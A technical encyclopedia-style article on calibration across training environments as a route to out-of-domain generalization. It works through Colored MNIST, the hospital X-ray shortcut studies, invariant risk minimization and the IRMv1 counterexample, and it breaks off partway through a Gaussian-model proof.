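# Calibration across training environments and out-of-domain generalization

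## What does it mean to be calibrated in every training environment?

A classifier that outputs probabilities is calibrated when those probabilities match frequencies. For example, of all the patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of illness, 90% are ill. Calibration across training environments is stricter because the training data come from several environments, such as hospitals, countries or years, and the probabilities must match the frequencies in each one separately. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, proposed this property as a way to address a common failure of machine learning, the drop in accuracy on data from environments not included in training. They claim, roughly, that a model whose probabilities are right in every training environment is unlikely to depend on correlations that hold only in some of them.

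### Environments and spurious features

An environment, also called a domain, is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Out-of-domain (OOD) generalization is a model's performance on data from an environment not used in training.

Ordinary training ignores which environment each example came from. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools all the data and looks for the model with the lowest average loss. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that people usually also shuffle the data, which destroys the record of which patterns were stable from one source to the next. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, and it then fails on a cow at the beach.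 If pasture appears behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another, the difference is a hint that the background is not what makes the animal a cow, but pooling the two sets removes that hint.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from an Indiana network of hospitals, though the Indiana estimate rests on only 39 pneumonia cases. Much of the internal score had little to do with lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH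 images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each site. When the team resampled the data to give one hospital about ten times the pneumonia rate of the other, the pneumonia network did better on new images from those two hospitals but not on the Indiana images.

Classifiers for COVID-19 had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from new hospital systems. In *On calibration and out-of-domain generalization*, a talk on the work with Wald, Shalit (2022) says such models used features such as the left and right markers on the film and whether the shoulder was in view. These features are spurious, meaning that their relation to the label changes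 between environments. ERM picks them up because they can predict well where the training data came from.

### Calibration on the pool and in each hospital

Write $f(X)$ for the probability that a classifier assigns to input $X$, and $Y$ for the label, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = p] = p.$$

Multi-domain calibration adds the environment $E$ to the condition. For every training environment $e$, and every value $p$ that the classifier outputs there,

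$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = p,\ E = e] = p.$$

An example from Wald and colleagues shows the gap between the two definitions. Among patients given a predicted probability of 0.9, 85% turn out to be ill in one hospital and 95% in another. If each hospital has 1,000 such patients, 1,800 of the 2,000 are ill, which is exactly 90%, so the prediction looks correct in the pooled data even though it is wrong in both hospitals. The errors cancel fully only because the two groups are the same size. If the first hospital supplied three quarters of the patients, the pooled rate would be 87.5% and some of the error would show. Whatever leads the classifier to output 0.9 evidently indicates a different risk in each hospital, so there is little reason to trust the prediction in a third. Wald and colleagues treat this as grounds for suspicion, not proof, and say only that agreement in both hospitals "may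 be a sign" of robustness.

To put one number on miscalibration, practitioners mostly use the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into $B$ bins, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and averages the gap in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ the average predicted probability in the bin and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share of its cases that have the label. Wald and colleagues use ten bins. For the patients with a predicted probability of 0.9, the gap is 0 in the pooled data and 0.05 in each hospital.

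ECE has known defects. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, gives a small example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A predictor that outputs 1/2 for both is perfectly calibrated. If its outputs shift slightly below 1/2 for the first input and slightly above 1/2 for the second, the ECE without bins jumps from 0 to almost 1/2, although the predictor is the same for any practical purpose. Binning is supposed to prevent such jumps, but in these cases the result can depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Small differences in ECE between two models therefore call for some caution.

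Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025) write in *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* that medical prediction models commonly perform differently from one hospital to another, most notably in calibration. They check ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals. After they merged a few small centres, the share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% in one centre to 72% in another. The pooled calibration curve suggests that ADNEX somewhat underestimates risk, but a doctor also needs to know how far her own hospital may be from that average. Barreñada and colleagues therefore estimate a curve for each centre and an interval for a hypothetical new one. Calibration varied far more in the X-ray networks of Zech and colleagues. The slope of a calibration plot should be 1, and theirs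 ranged from 0.047 for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH to 10.4 for one trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai.

### The running example: digits and colours

Hospital data are too messy to work through by hand, so most of the debate in the literature uses a toy problem, Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as follows.

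1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, and even a perfect reader of digits can now be right only 75% of the time.
3. Colour the image red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other, 0.9 in the test environment.

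Colour thus matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment. A network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same kind of network, using greyscale images, reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, replaced the images with two binary features, one for the digit and one for the colour. The digit feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The colour feature agrees with it 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% at test. Labels 0 and 1 are equally common, and the two features are independent given the label. In this version, one can work out exactly what ERM does.

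In the pooled training data, with each environment weighted equally, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. Suppose the digit indicates label 1 and the colour indicates label 0. If the label is 1, the digit is right and the colour wrong, which has probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125. If the label is 0, the digit is wrong and the colour right, which has probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125. The probability of label 1 is then 0.1125 / (0.1125 + 0.2125), or about 0.35, so the best prediction on the pooled data is label 0, as the colour indicates. The same holds when the digit indicates 0 and the colour 1. ERM's classifier therefore always predicts the label that the colour indicates, and the digit affects only its confidence.

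ERM's predictor is the right choice in training, with 85% accuracy against 75% for a rule that reads the digit. Kamath and colleagues measure loss as half the squared error, with labels written as −1 and +1. On the training environments, ERM's predictor has an average loss of about 0.22 and the digit rule 0.375. In the test environment, ERM's predictor is wrong 90% of the time and its loss rises to 0.985, nearly twice the 0.5 of a predictor that always answers "fifty-fifty". The digit rule's loss stays at 0.375.

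ERM's predictor also shows the same pattern as the two hospitals. The table compares the probability it gives label 1 with the true frequency of label 1 in each environment, calculated as above.

| Digit points to | Colour points to | ERM's probability of label 1 | True rate, colour 90% reliable | True rate, colour 80% reliable | True rate at test, colour 10% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.923 | 0.250 |
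| 1 | 0 | 0.346 | 0.250 | 0.429 | 0.964 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.654 | 0.750 | 0.571 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.750 |

ERM's predictor has an ECE of zero on the pooled training data, about 0.04 in each training environment, and about 0.64 at test. Most people would accept an error of 0.04. The digit rule, which outputs 0.75 or 0.25, is exactly calibrated in all three environments. The disagreement between the two training columns reveals the problem with ERM's predictor before anyone sees the test data, but it is visible only if somebody has kept the environments separate.

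### Why calibration needs accuracy beside it

A predictor that outputs 0.5 for every input is also calibrated in all three environments, since half of the labels are 1 in each, but it is useless. Gopalan and Hu make the general point that a predictor that always outputs the average label and the best possible predictor are both perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone does not distinguish them.

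They differ in sharpness, the degree to which predictions move away from the average towards 0 and 1. With labels 0 and 1, the expected squared error of a calibrated predictor is the average of $p(1-p)$ over its outputs, so a sharper calibrated predictor is more accurate. The constant 0.5 has an error of 0.25, and the digit rule has an error of 0.1875. A sensible aim is therefore to find the most accurate predictor among those calibrated in every environment, and Wald and colleagues combine their calibration criteria with some safeguard for accuracy for this reason.

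The useless solution of predicting the same probability for every tumour can't always be calibrated in every real hospital. When 16% of tumours are malignant in one centre and 72% in another, no single probability is right in both.

### What may differ between environments

No method can prepare a model for an environment that differs from the training data in arbitrary ways. Wald and colleagues use a causal graph to specify which differences they allow. In this diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first may change the distribution of the second. Their example is predicting lung cancer from patient records, where each hospital is an environment.

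Causal features, such as smoking, have an arrow into the label. The hospital has an arrow into them, because smoking rates differ between places. Stable symptoms, such as infections visible on the X-ray, receive an arrow only from the label, because cancer looks the same on an X-ray wherever it is taken. Spurious symptoms, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays, receive arrows from both the label and the hospital. If one hospital marks the X-rays of patients it already suspects of having cancer and another marks them for an unrelated reason, the same mark is strong evidence of cancer at the first hospital and no evidence at the second. In the toy problem, colour is the spurious symptom. It isn't necessary to know in advance which type each feature is.

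Given the graph, a summary of the inputs, $\Phi(X)$, contains a spurious correlation if the label still depends on the environment once $\Phi(X)$ is known. The summary can be anything computed from the inputs, including the classifier's own output. Dropping the technicians' marks does not always remove this dependence, although the appendix of Wald and colleagues reads as if it does. Shalit notes in his talk that the problem also arises when a model leaves out the causal features. A model that uses the film but not smoking has this problem, because the same shadow means cancer more often in a hospital with more smokers.

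The argument also relies heavily on two further assumptions, that the graph has no hidden variables and that it has no arrow from the environment directly to the label. With such an arrow, patients with identical records could have any chance of cancer in a new hospital, whatever we did with the old ones. Ordinary differences in labelling can break the second assumption in real data. In the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, curators labelled the Indiana images by hand from the radiologists' reports, while two different text-processing programs labelled those from NIH and Mount Sinai. The same X-ray with the same report could have received a different label depending on where it came from, which is an arrow from hospital to label.

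## Why is this a form of invariance, and how does it differ from invariant risk minimization?

Wald and colleagues apply their test for spurious correlations to the smallest useful summary of the inputs, the single number that a classifier outputs. They call a classifier $f$ invariant if, for any two training environments $e$ and $e'$ and any value $\alpha$ that it outputs in both,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = \alpha,\ E = e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = \alpha,\ E = e'].$$

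A classifier is invariant if, among the inputs that receive the same output $\alpha$, the fraction with label 1 is the same in every environment. Because labels are either 0 or 1, this fraction determines the label's whole distribution, so the label is independent of the environment given the output. Multi-domain calibration also requires the fraction to equal $\alpha$. For example, if a classifier outputs 0.9 for certain patients and 70% of them are ill in every hospital, its output is invariant but not calibrated.

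Researchers in algorithmic fairness use the same two conditions, with groups of people in place of environments. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) set out the correspondence in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*. A score has "test fairness" if people with the same score have the same outcome rate whichever group they belong to, and it is "well-calibrated" if that rate also equals the score.

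### One correction for all environments

Wald and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant. Conversely, a single relabelling of an invariant classifier's outputs makes it calibrated in every training environment without raising its squared error in any of them.

Calibration in every environment implies invariance, because if the average label among examples with output $\alpha$ is $\alpha$ in every environment, then that average is the same in every environment.

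For the other direction, suppose that $f$ is invariant, and let $g(\alpha)$ be the label rate among the cases with output $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ occurs in several environments, invariance makes this rate the same in all of them, whereas for most classifiers it would vary and each environment would need its own $g$. If $\alpha$ occurs in only one environment, there is only one rate. So a single function $g$ gives the label rate in every environment, and the new predictor is $g(f(X))$.

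The new predictor is calibrated in each environment. The function $g$ may map several old outputs to the same new value $\beta$, but only if the label rate at each of them is $\beta$. The combined label rate for cases with those outputs is therefore also $\beta$, regardless of how often each output occurs.

The claim about squared error follows from an identity that holds in every environment $e$:

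$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f)^2 \mid e] = \mathbb{E}[(Y - g(f))^2 \mid e] + \mathbb{E}[(g(f) - f)^2 \mid e].$$

The cross term vanishes because the label averages g(f) at each output of $f$. Relabelling therefore lowers the error by the last term, the average squared size of the correction, which is never negative. For instance, an overconfident version of the digit rule from the two-feature example outputs 0.9 or 0.1 when the true rates are 0.75 and 0.25. Its squared error is 0.21 in every environment. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.75 and 0.1 as 0.25 corrects each output by 0.15, which lowers the error by 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, to 0.1875.

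Classification error can't rise either, as Wald and colleagues note. After the relabelling, thresholding at 1/2 gives the more common label for each old output, and no other rule based on those outputs makes fewer mistakes. The function $g$ doesn't have to preserve order. For example, a classifier that outputs 0.25 when the digit indicates 1 and 0.75 when it indicates 0 is also invariant, and $g$ swaps the two values.

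ERM's predictor is beyond this kind of repair. Its output of 0.346, for instance, stands for a true rate of 0.250 in one training environment and 0.429 in the other, and whatever single number replaces it will be wrong somewhere. The lemma thus separates two kinds of miscalibration. If a model is wrong by the same amount everywhere, a correction to its outputs is enough, but if the error differs between environments, the model itself has to change. (The invariance condition also has a loophole, discussed later: it compares nothing if a model's outputs in different environments never overlap.)

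### The fifteen groupings of four inputs

In the two-feature example, we can find every predictor that is calibrated in both training environments. Digit and colour each indicate 0 or 1, so there are only four possible inputs. A calibrated predictor is determined by which inputs it gives the same output, because that output must equal the label rate among those inputs. A grouping of the inputs therefore yields a predictor that is calibrated in both environments only if every group has the same label rate in both.

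No input can form a group by itself, because the true rate of label 1 at each of the four inputs differs between the two training environments, as the table for ERM's predictor showed.

Four inputs can be sorted into groups in fifteen ways, and eleven of these put at least one input in a group by itself. The table shows the other four ways.

| How the inputs are grouped | Rates of label 1, colour 90% reliable | Rates of label 1, colour 80% reliable | Predictor calibrated in both |
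|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.5 | 0.5 | Always 0.5 |
| By digit | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | Digit rule |
| By colour | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | None |
| By whether digit and colour agree | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Always 0.5 |

The last grouping depends on colour, and the label rate within each group is the same in both environments. But the rate is 0.5 for both groups, so a calibrated predictor gives them the same prediction. That leaves the digit rule and the constant. The digit rule has the lower squared error, so the most accurate predictor calibrated in both environments does not use colour.

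Kamath and colleagues carried out this enumeration for invariant risk minimization and prove that any two training environments with different colour noise give the same answer, so more environments of the same kind would rule out nothing further. Nobody can list the groupings for photographs or lab values, so the method doesn't carry over to them, and guarantees there need assumptions about how the data arise.

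### What invariant risk minimization requires

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) approaches the problem through the model's internal summary of the inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. They look for a representation on which one and the same classifier is best in every training environment. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the problem is

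$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Their introductory example is a regression. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

$X_1$ also has variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing $Y$ on both variables gives coefficients of about 0.09 for $X_1$ and 0.91 for $X_2$ in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best coefficient for $X_2$ depends on the environment, so a representation that keeps both variables fails the IRM condition, while one that keeps only $X_1$ meets it.

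Arjovsky and colleagues observed the link to label rates, and Kamath and colleagues proved it in full. Under squared loss, the best prediction at a given value $z$ of the representation is the average label there, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = z, E = e]$. One classifier can therefore be best in two environments exactly when these averages agree at every $z$ that occurs in both, in which case the shared average is such a classifier. The same argument holds under log loss, because the best score is the log-odds, which corresponds one-to-one with the label rate. Taking the classifier's own output as the representation gives the invariance condition of Wald and colleagues.

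Which classifiers count as invariant depends on the loss. If the loss only counted mistakes, the best classifier would simply predict the more common label at each value of the representation. In the two-feature example, the colour indicates the more common label at every input in both training environments. A rule that follows the colour would therefore be optimal in both and count as invariant, even though the label rates differ between them.

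Under squared loss, the predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint are exactly those with multi-domain calibration, meaning that they are calibrated in every training environment. If $w$ is the best classifier on $\Phi$ in every environment, its output at each value of $\Phi$ is the label rate there. Cases that share an output $\beta$ therefore have label rate $\beta$, so the predictor is calibrated in every environment. Conversely, if $f$ is calibrated in every environment, $f$ can serve as the representation, with a classifier that returns its value unchanged. No other function of $f$ has a lower squared error in any environment, so the pair satisfies the constraint. IRM in its original form therefore means finding the predictor with the lowest total training loss among those calibrated in every training environment.

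This works only if the classifier on top of the representation is the best one. Suppose the representation is smoking status, and the cancer rate among smokers is the same in every hospital, as is the rate among non-smokers. A classifier that ignores smoking status and outputs one probability for everyone is still miscalibrated wherever the share of smokers is different. Liu and colleagues therefore require the representation to contain no detail beyond what matters for the label before they treat the final score as fair in the sense above. The best classifier under squared loss removes such detail by itself, since it outputs only the label rate.

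For numerical labels, the two ideas differ. IRM compares only averages, while Wald and colleagues define calibration for regression with two outputs, one for the mean of $Y$ and one for the mean of $Y^2$, and require both to be right in every environment. In the regression example, the prediction $Y = X_1$ is right on average in every environment, but the noise around it has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. IRM permits this predictor, and Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately allow the noise to change because it does not affect the best prediction. No predictor based on $X_1$ alone meets the stricter calibration condition. The rest of this section covers only binary labels, where this difference does not arise.

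IRM's constraint and multi-domain calibration are also equally fragile when they must hold exactly. Kamath and colleagues consider three environments in which the digit noise is 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 instead of 0.25 in all three. Differences of this size easily arise from sampling. The label rate for a given digit then differs slightly between environments, so only the constant predictor satisfies either condition exactly, even though the digit rule's probabilities are off by at most half a percentage point. A usable method therefore has to measure how far a predictor is from satisfying the condition, and in practice IRM and calibration differ mostly in how they measure this.

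### From IRM to IRMv1

The IRM problem is also very hard to solve directly. Checking the constraint for one environment requires finding the best classifier on $\Phi$ in that environment, and $\Phi$ changes at every step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical substitute, IRMv1.

1. They replaced each constraint with a penalty, added to the training loss with a weight $\lambda$, and considered only linear classifiers $w$.
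2. They needed a measure of how far $w$ is from the best classifier in an environment. The obvious choice, the distance between the two, behaves badly. In the regression example, let the representation keep $X_1$ and multiply $X_2$ by a constant $c$, so that the invariant solution is $c = 0$. As $c$ shrinks, least squares compensates with an ever larger coefficient on the second feature, and the distance jumps at exactly the point that training should reach. The distance also goes to zero as $c$ becomes very large. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$, which is zero when $w$ is the best linear classifier, varies smoothly with $c$.
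3. They fixed $w$. Otherwise one could shrink $\Phi$, enlarge $w$ to match, and so drive the penalty towards zero without changing a single prediction. Since any rescaling of $w$ can be absorbed into $\Phi$, nothing is lost by setting $w$ to the number 1 and letting $\Phi$ output the prediction itself.

With $f$ for that prediction, the objective is

$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

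The penalty is zero in an environment when slightly scaling all the scores up or down by the same factor would not reduce the loss there. This condition is much weaker than IRM's, which requires that no function of the representation have a lower loss than $w$ in that environment, because the penalty compares $w$ only with multiples of itself.

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that, with the restriction to linear classifiers, a predictor can avoid the penalty without being invariant. For example, a representation that outputs 0 for every input has no penalty in any environment, even if the average label is far from 0 and varies across environments. They expected the ordinary loss term to exclude such cases, but left open whether the penalty and the loss together exclude every non-invariant predictor.

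### IRMv1 as a single calibration test

Calibration can be written as a long list of tests, and IRMv1 is one item on the list. A predictor $f$ is calibrated in environment $e$ if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f)\,h(f) \mid E = e] = 0 \quad \text{for every bounded function } h.$$

If $f$ is calibrated, then $Y - f$ averages zero at each output value, so it still averages zero when we weight each case by any function $h(f)$ of the output. Conversely, if this weighted average is zero for every $h$, then it is zero when $h(f)$ is the calibration error, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f, E = e] - f$. In that case the weighted average equals the average squared calibration error, which is zero only if there is no error at any output that occurs with positive probability.

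Each choice of $h$ gives a different test. With $h = 1$ it only compares the average prediction with the average label. If $h$ is 1 for outputs in a narrow range and 0 elsewhere, it tests calibration in that range. For IRMv1, the derivative of the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wf - Y)^2$ at $w = 1$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(f - Y)\,f \mid E = e] = 0,$$

which is the test with $h(f) = f$. Under log loss, the model multiplies its raw score $s$ by $w$ before converting it to a probability, and the derivative is $\mathbb{E}[(f - Y)\,s \mid E = e]$. The score $s$ is the logit of $f$, that is $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$, so IRMv1 is then the test with $h(f) = \operatorname{logit}(f)$.

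A predictor that is calibrated in every training environment has no IRMv1 penalty in any of them. But a predictor with no penalty can still be miscalibrated, because probabilities that are too high at some outputs can offset probabilities that are too low at others. The kernel penalty that Wald and colleagues propose for training avoids this problem by covering all functions $h$ at once.

Under squared loss, the IRMv1 test depends on how we code the labels. With labels 0 and 1, it weights each case's error by the predicted probability $p$. With labels −1 and 1, the prediction becomes $2p - 1$, which is then the weight. A predictor can therefore pass the test under one coding and fail it under the other, whereas calibration is the same under both.

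### A predictor that passes IRMv1 and still uses colour

Kamath and colleagues answered the open question using the two-feature example with different noise levels. The digit is now wrong 10% of the time. The colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. They write labels and features as −1 and 1, so a prediction of 0 means a 50% chance of label 1, and a prediction of 0.8 means a 90% chance. The errors below are full squared errors, which are twice the losses they report.

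By symmetry they consider predictors that change sign when both features do, and these have the form $f = u x_1 + v x_2$, where $x_1$ is the digit and $x_2$ the colour. Let $a = 1 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.8$ be the correlation between digit and label, and let $b_e$ be the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. The digit and the colour are independent given the label, so their correlation with each other is $a b_e$. The IRMv1 condition, $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$, becomes

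$$u^2 + v^2 + 2uv\,a b_e = u a + v b_e.$$

In a single environment, this equation describes an ellipse of predictors with zero penalty. The predictors calibrated in that environment are isolated points on the ellipse, as Wald and colleagues show in a plot of the same example. Two training environments give two ellipses, and in the limit of a very strong penalty, IRMv1 permits only the predictors where the ellipses cross.

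One can find the crossings by hand with a derivation that Kamath and colleagues credit to Léon Bottou. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's gives $2uva = v$, so either $v = 0$ or $u = 1/(2a)$.

If $v = 0$, the equation reduces to $u^2 = ua$. The solutions are $u = 0$, the constant predictor, and $u = 0.8$, the digit rule. These are also the only two predictors calibrated in both environments.

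If $u = 1/(2a) = 0.625$, the terms with $b_e$ cancel, and what remains is $u^2 + v^2 = ua = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Hence

$$v^2 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2} = 0.109, \qquad v = \pm 0.331.$$

With the positive sign, the predictor outputs $0.625 + 0.331 = 0.956$ when the digit and colour both indicate 1, and $0.625 - 0.331 = 0.294$ when the digit indicates 1 and the colour indicates −1. Its penalty is zero in both environments even though it uses the colour.

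It also has the lowest training error of the four. Any predictor with zero penalty has $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$, so its squared error is $1 - \mathbb{E}[fY]$. For this predictor, that equals $\tfrac{1}{2} - 0.331\,b_e$, which is 0.302 in one training environment and 0.335 in the other, an average of 0.318. The digit rule has an error of $1 - a^2 = 0.36$ in both. IRMv1 with a strong penalty therefore selects the predictor that uses colour. In the test environment, the colour's correlation with the label is −0.8, and this predictor's error rises to $0.5 + 0.265$, or about 0.76.

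| Predictor | Output when both indicate 1 | Output when digit indicates 1, colour −1 | Error, colour noise 0.2 | Error, colour noise 0.25 | Error at test, colour noise 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.300 | 0.322 | 0.607 |
| Selected by IRMv1 | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.302 | 0.335 | 0.765 |
| Digit rule | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(For ERM at test, Kamath and colleagues print a loss of 0.28, but their predictor gives 0.30, which is half of the 0.607 in the table. The ranking is the same either way.)

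IRMv1 is meant to remove the reliance on colour, but it relies on colour more than ordinary training (ERM) does. Kamath and colleagues find that as $\lambda$ grows, the solution moves smoothly from ERM's predictor to the one IRMv1 selects, and the weight on colour rises from about 0.25 to 0.33. Adding training environments does not help if their colour noise stays below about 0.29, because below that level the predictor that uses colour has a lower error than the digit rule.

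The predictor passes because its errors at different outputs cancel. When digit and colour both indicate 1, it outputs 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other, so the output is too high in both. When the digit indicates 1 and the colour −1, it outputs 0.294, but the average labels are 0.385 and 0.500, so the output is too low in both. IRMv1 weights each error by the size of the output and by how often it occurs. In the environment with colour noise 0.2, the two weighted errors are about −0.0069 and +0.0069. A calibration check at either output would have detected these errors.

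This harm is entirely in the predicted probabilities. The predictor's sign always follows the digit, so its accuracy is 90% in every environment, including test, the same as the digit rule's. Measuring only accuracy would therefore not reveal the failure. At test, when the digit and colour both indicate 1, the predictor gives label 1 a probability of 98%, but the true rate is 50%. When the digit still indicates 1 but the colour indicates −1, it gives 65%, but the true rate is about 99%. A doctor who used these probabilities to decide whom to treat first would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

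### Why the original example did not show the problem

The failure does not occur on Colored MNIST, where the digit noise is 0.25. The correlation between digit and label is then $a = 0.5$, so a predictor that uses colour would need a digit weight of $u = 1/(2a) = 1$. It would also need $u^2 + v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is impossible because $u^2$ alone is 1. The extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}$, which means digit noise below about 0.146 (or above 0.854, where the digit is reliably wrong). Without the symmetry assumption, some predictors at digit noise 0.25 still use colour and have zero penalty, but all of them have a higher training error than the digit rule. The single test therefore happens to be enough on the problem Arjovsky and colleagues used to demonstrate IRMv1.

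Kamath and colleagues also find this failure under log loss, with digit noise of 0.05 and colour noise of 0.1 and 0.2, and they report that it can occur whenever the digit noise is below 0.077. In their example, the predictor that IRMv1 selects gives label 1 a probability of 99.3% when both features indicate 1 and 71.2% when only the digit does. The digit rule would give 95% in both cases. When only the digit indicates 1, the true rates are 67.9% in one training environment and 82.6% in the other, so the prediction of 71.2% is too high in the first and too low in the second. In each environment, a small error in the opposite direction on the more common inputs offsets this error.

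*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that both theory and experiments have shown IRM to generalize poorly, so an approximate form of invariance may not generalize nearly as well as the exact one. The counterexample explains part of this, but it assumes exact solutions and unlimited data, which real training lacks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digit images, with 100 randomly chosen settings for each method. At the original noise levels, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. At the noise levels of the counterexample, the two were about equal, although IRMv1 should be worse according to the calculation. IRMv1 was most visibly worse when the team gave the network separate branches for digit and colour and made colour the stable feature.

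## When does calibration in every training environment provably remove spurious features?

Without further assumptions, a classifier that is calibrated in each of several hospitals is also calibrated on any mixture of their patients. In each hospital, 90% of the patients with output 0.9 are ill, so the same is true in the mixture, however many patients each hospital contributes. Calibration on the pooled data alone does not guarantee this, as the two-hospital example showed.

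The argument also applies to some distributions that are not mixtures. The average in each calibration test, $\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)\,h(f) \mid E=e]=0$, is linear in the environment's distribution. If two distributions pass the tests, so does any weighted sum of them whose weights add up to 1. Some weights may be negative, provided the result is still a probability distribution.

This explains why two environments are enough in the two-feature example. The environments differ only in how often the colour matches the label, so the test distribution equals eight times the second training distribution minus seven times the first (8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%). Any predictor calibrated in both training environments is therefore calibrated in the test environment and at every other level of colour reliability.

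When features take many values, a new environment can rarely be written as a weighted sum of the training environments. Suppose a lab value among ill patients follows a bell curve centred on 1 in one hospital and on 3 in another. No weighted sum of these two curves gives a bell curve centred on −1, so a guarantee for a third hospital with that curve requires a model of how the data arise.

### The linear-Gaussian model

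Wald and colleagues prove two theorems for Gaussian features. The first concerns classification with labels −1 and 1, and assumes the following.

- Label 1 has the same probability $\eta$ in every environment.
- The stable features $x$ are Gaussian given the label $y$, with mean $y\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ in every environment.
- The $d$ spurious features $z$ are Gaussian given the label, with mean $y\mu_e$ and covariance $\Sigma_e$, which depend on the environment $e$. Given the label, they are independent of the stable features.
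- The classifier computes a linear score $s = u^\top x + w^\top z$ and turns it into a probability with an invertible function, such as the logistic function.
- There are $k$ training environments with unlimited data in each, so there is no doubt about whether a classifier is calibrated.

Suppose $k > 2d$ and the environments are in "general position", a condition on how much they vary. Then every such classifier that is calibrated in all $k$ environments has $w = 0$, so it ignores the spurious features (Theorem 1). It also stays calibrated in any new environment that fits the model, because nothing it uses changes there.

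The proof starts from the distribution of the score. Given the label, the score in environment $e$ is Gaussian with mean $y m_e$ and variance $v_e$, where

$$m_e = u^\top\mu_0 + w^\top\mu_e, \qquad v_e = u^\top\Sigma_0 u + w^\top\Sigma_e w.$$

Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of label 1 at score $s$:

$$\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \frac{(s+m_e)^2-(s-m_e)^2}{2v_e} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \frac{2m_e}{v_e}\,s.$$

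A classifier attaches one probability to each score. If that probability is right everywhere, the log-odds must be equal in all environments, so the ratio $m_e/v_e$ must be the same in all of them. If the ratio is zero, the score says nothing about the label, and the only calibrated classifier outputs $\eta$ for everyone. Otherwise we can rescale the weights so that the ratio is 1. Then $m_e = v_e$, and moving the spurious terms to one side gives

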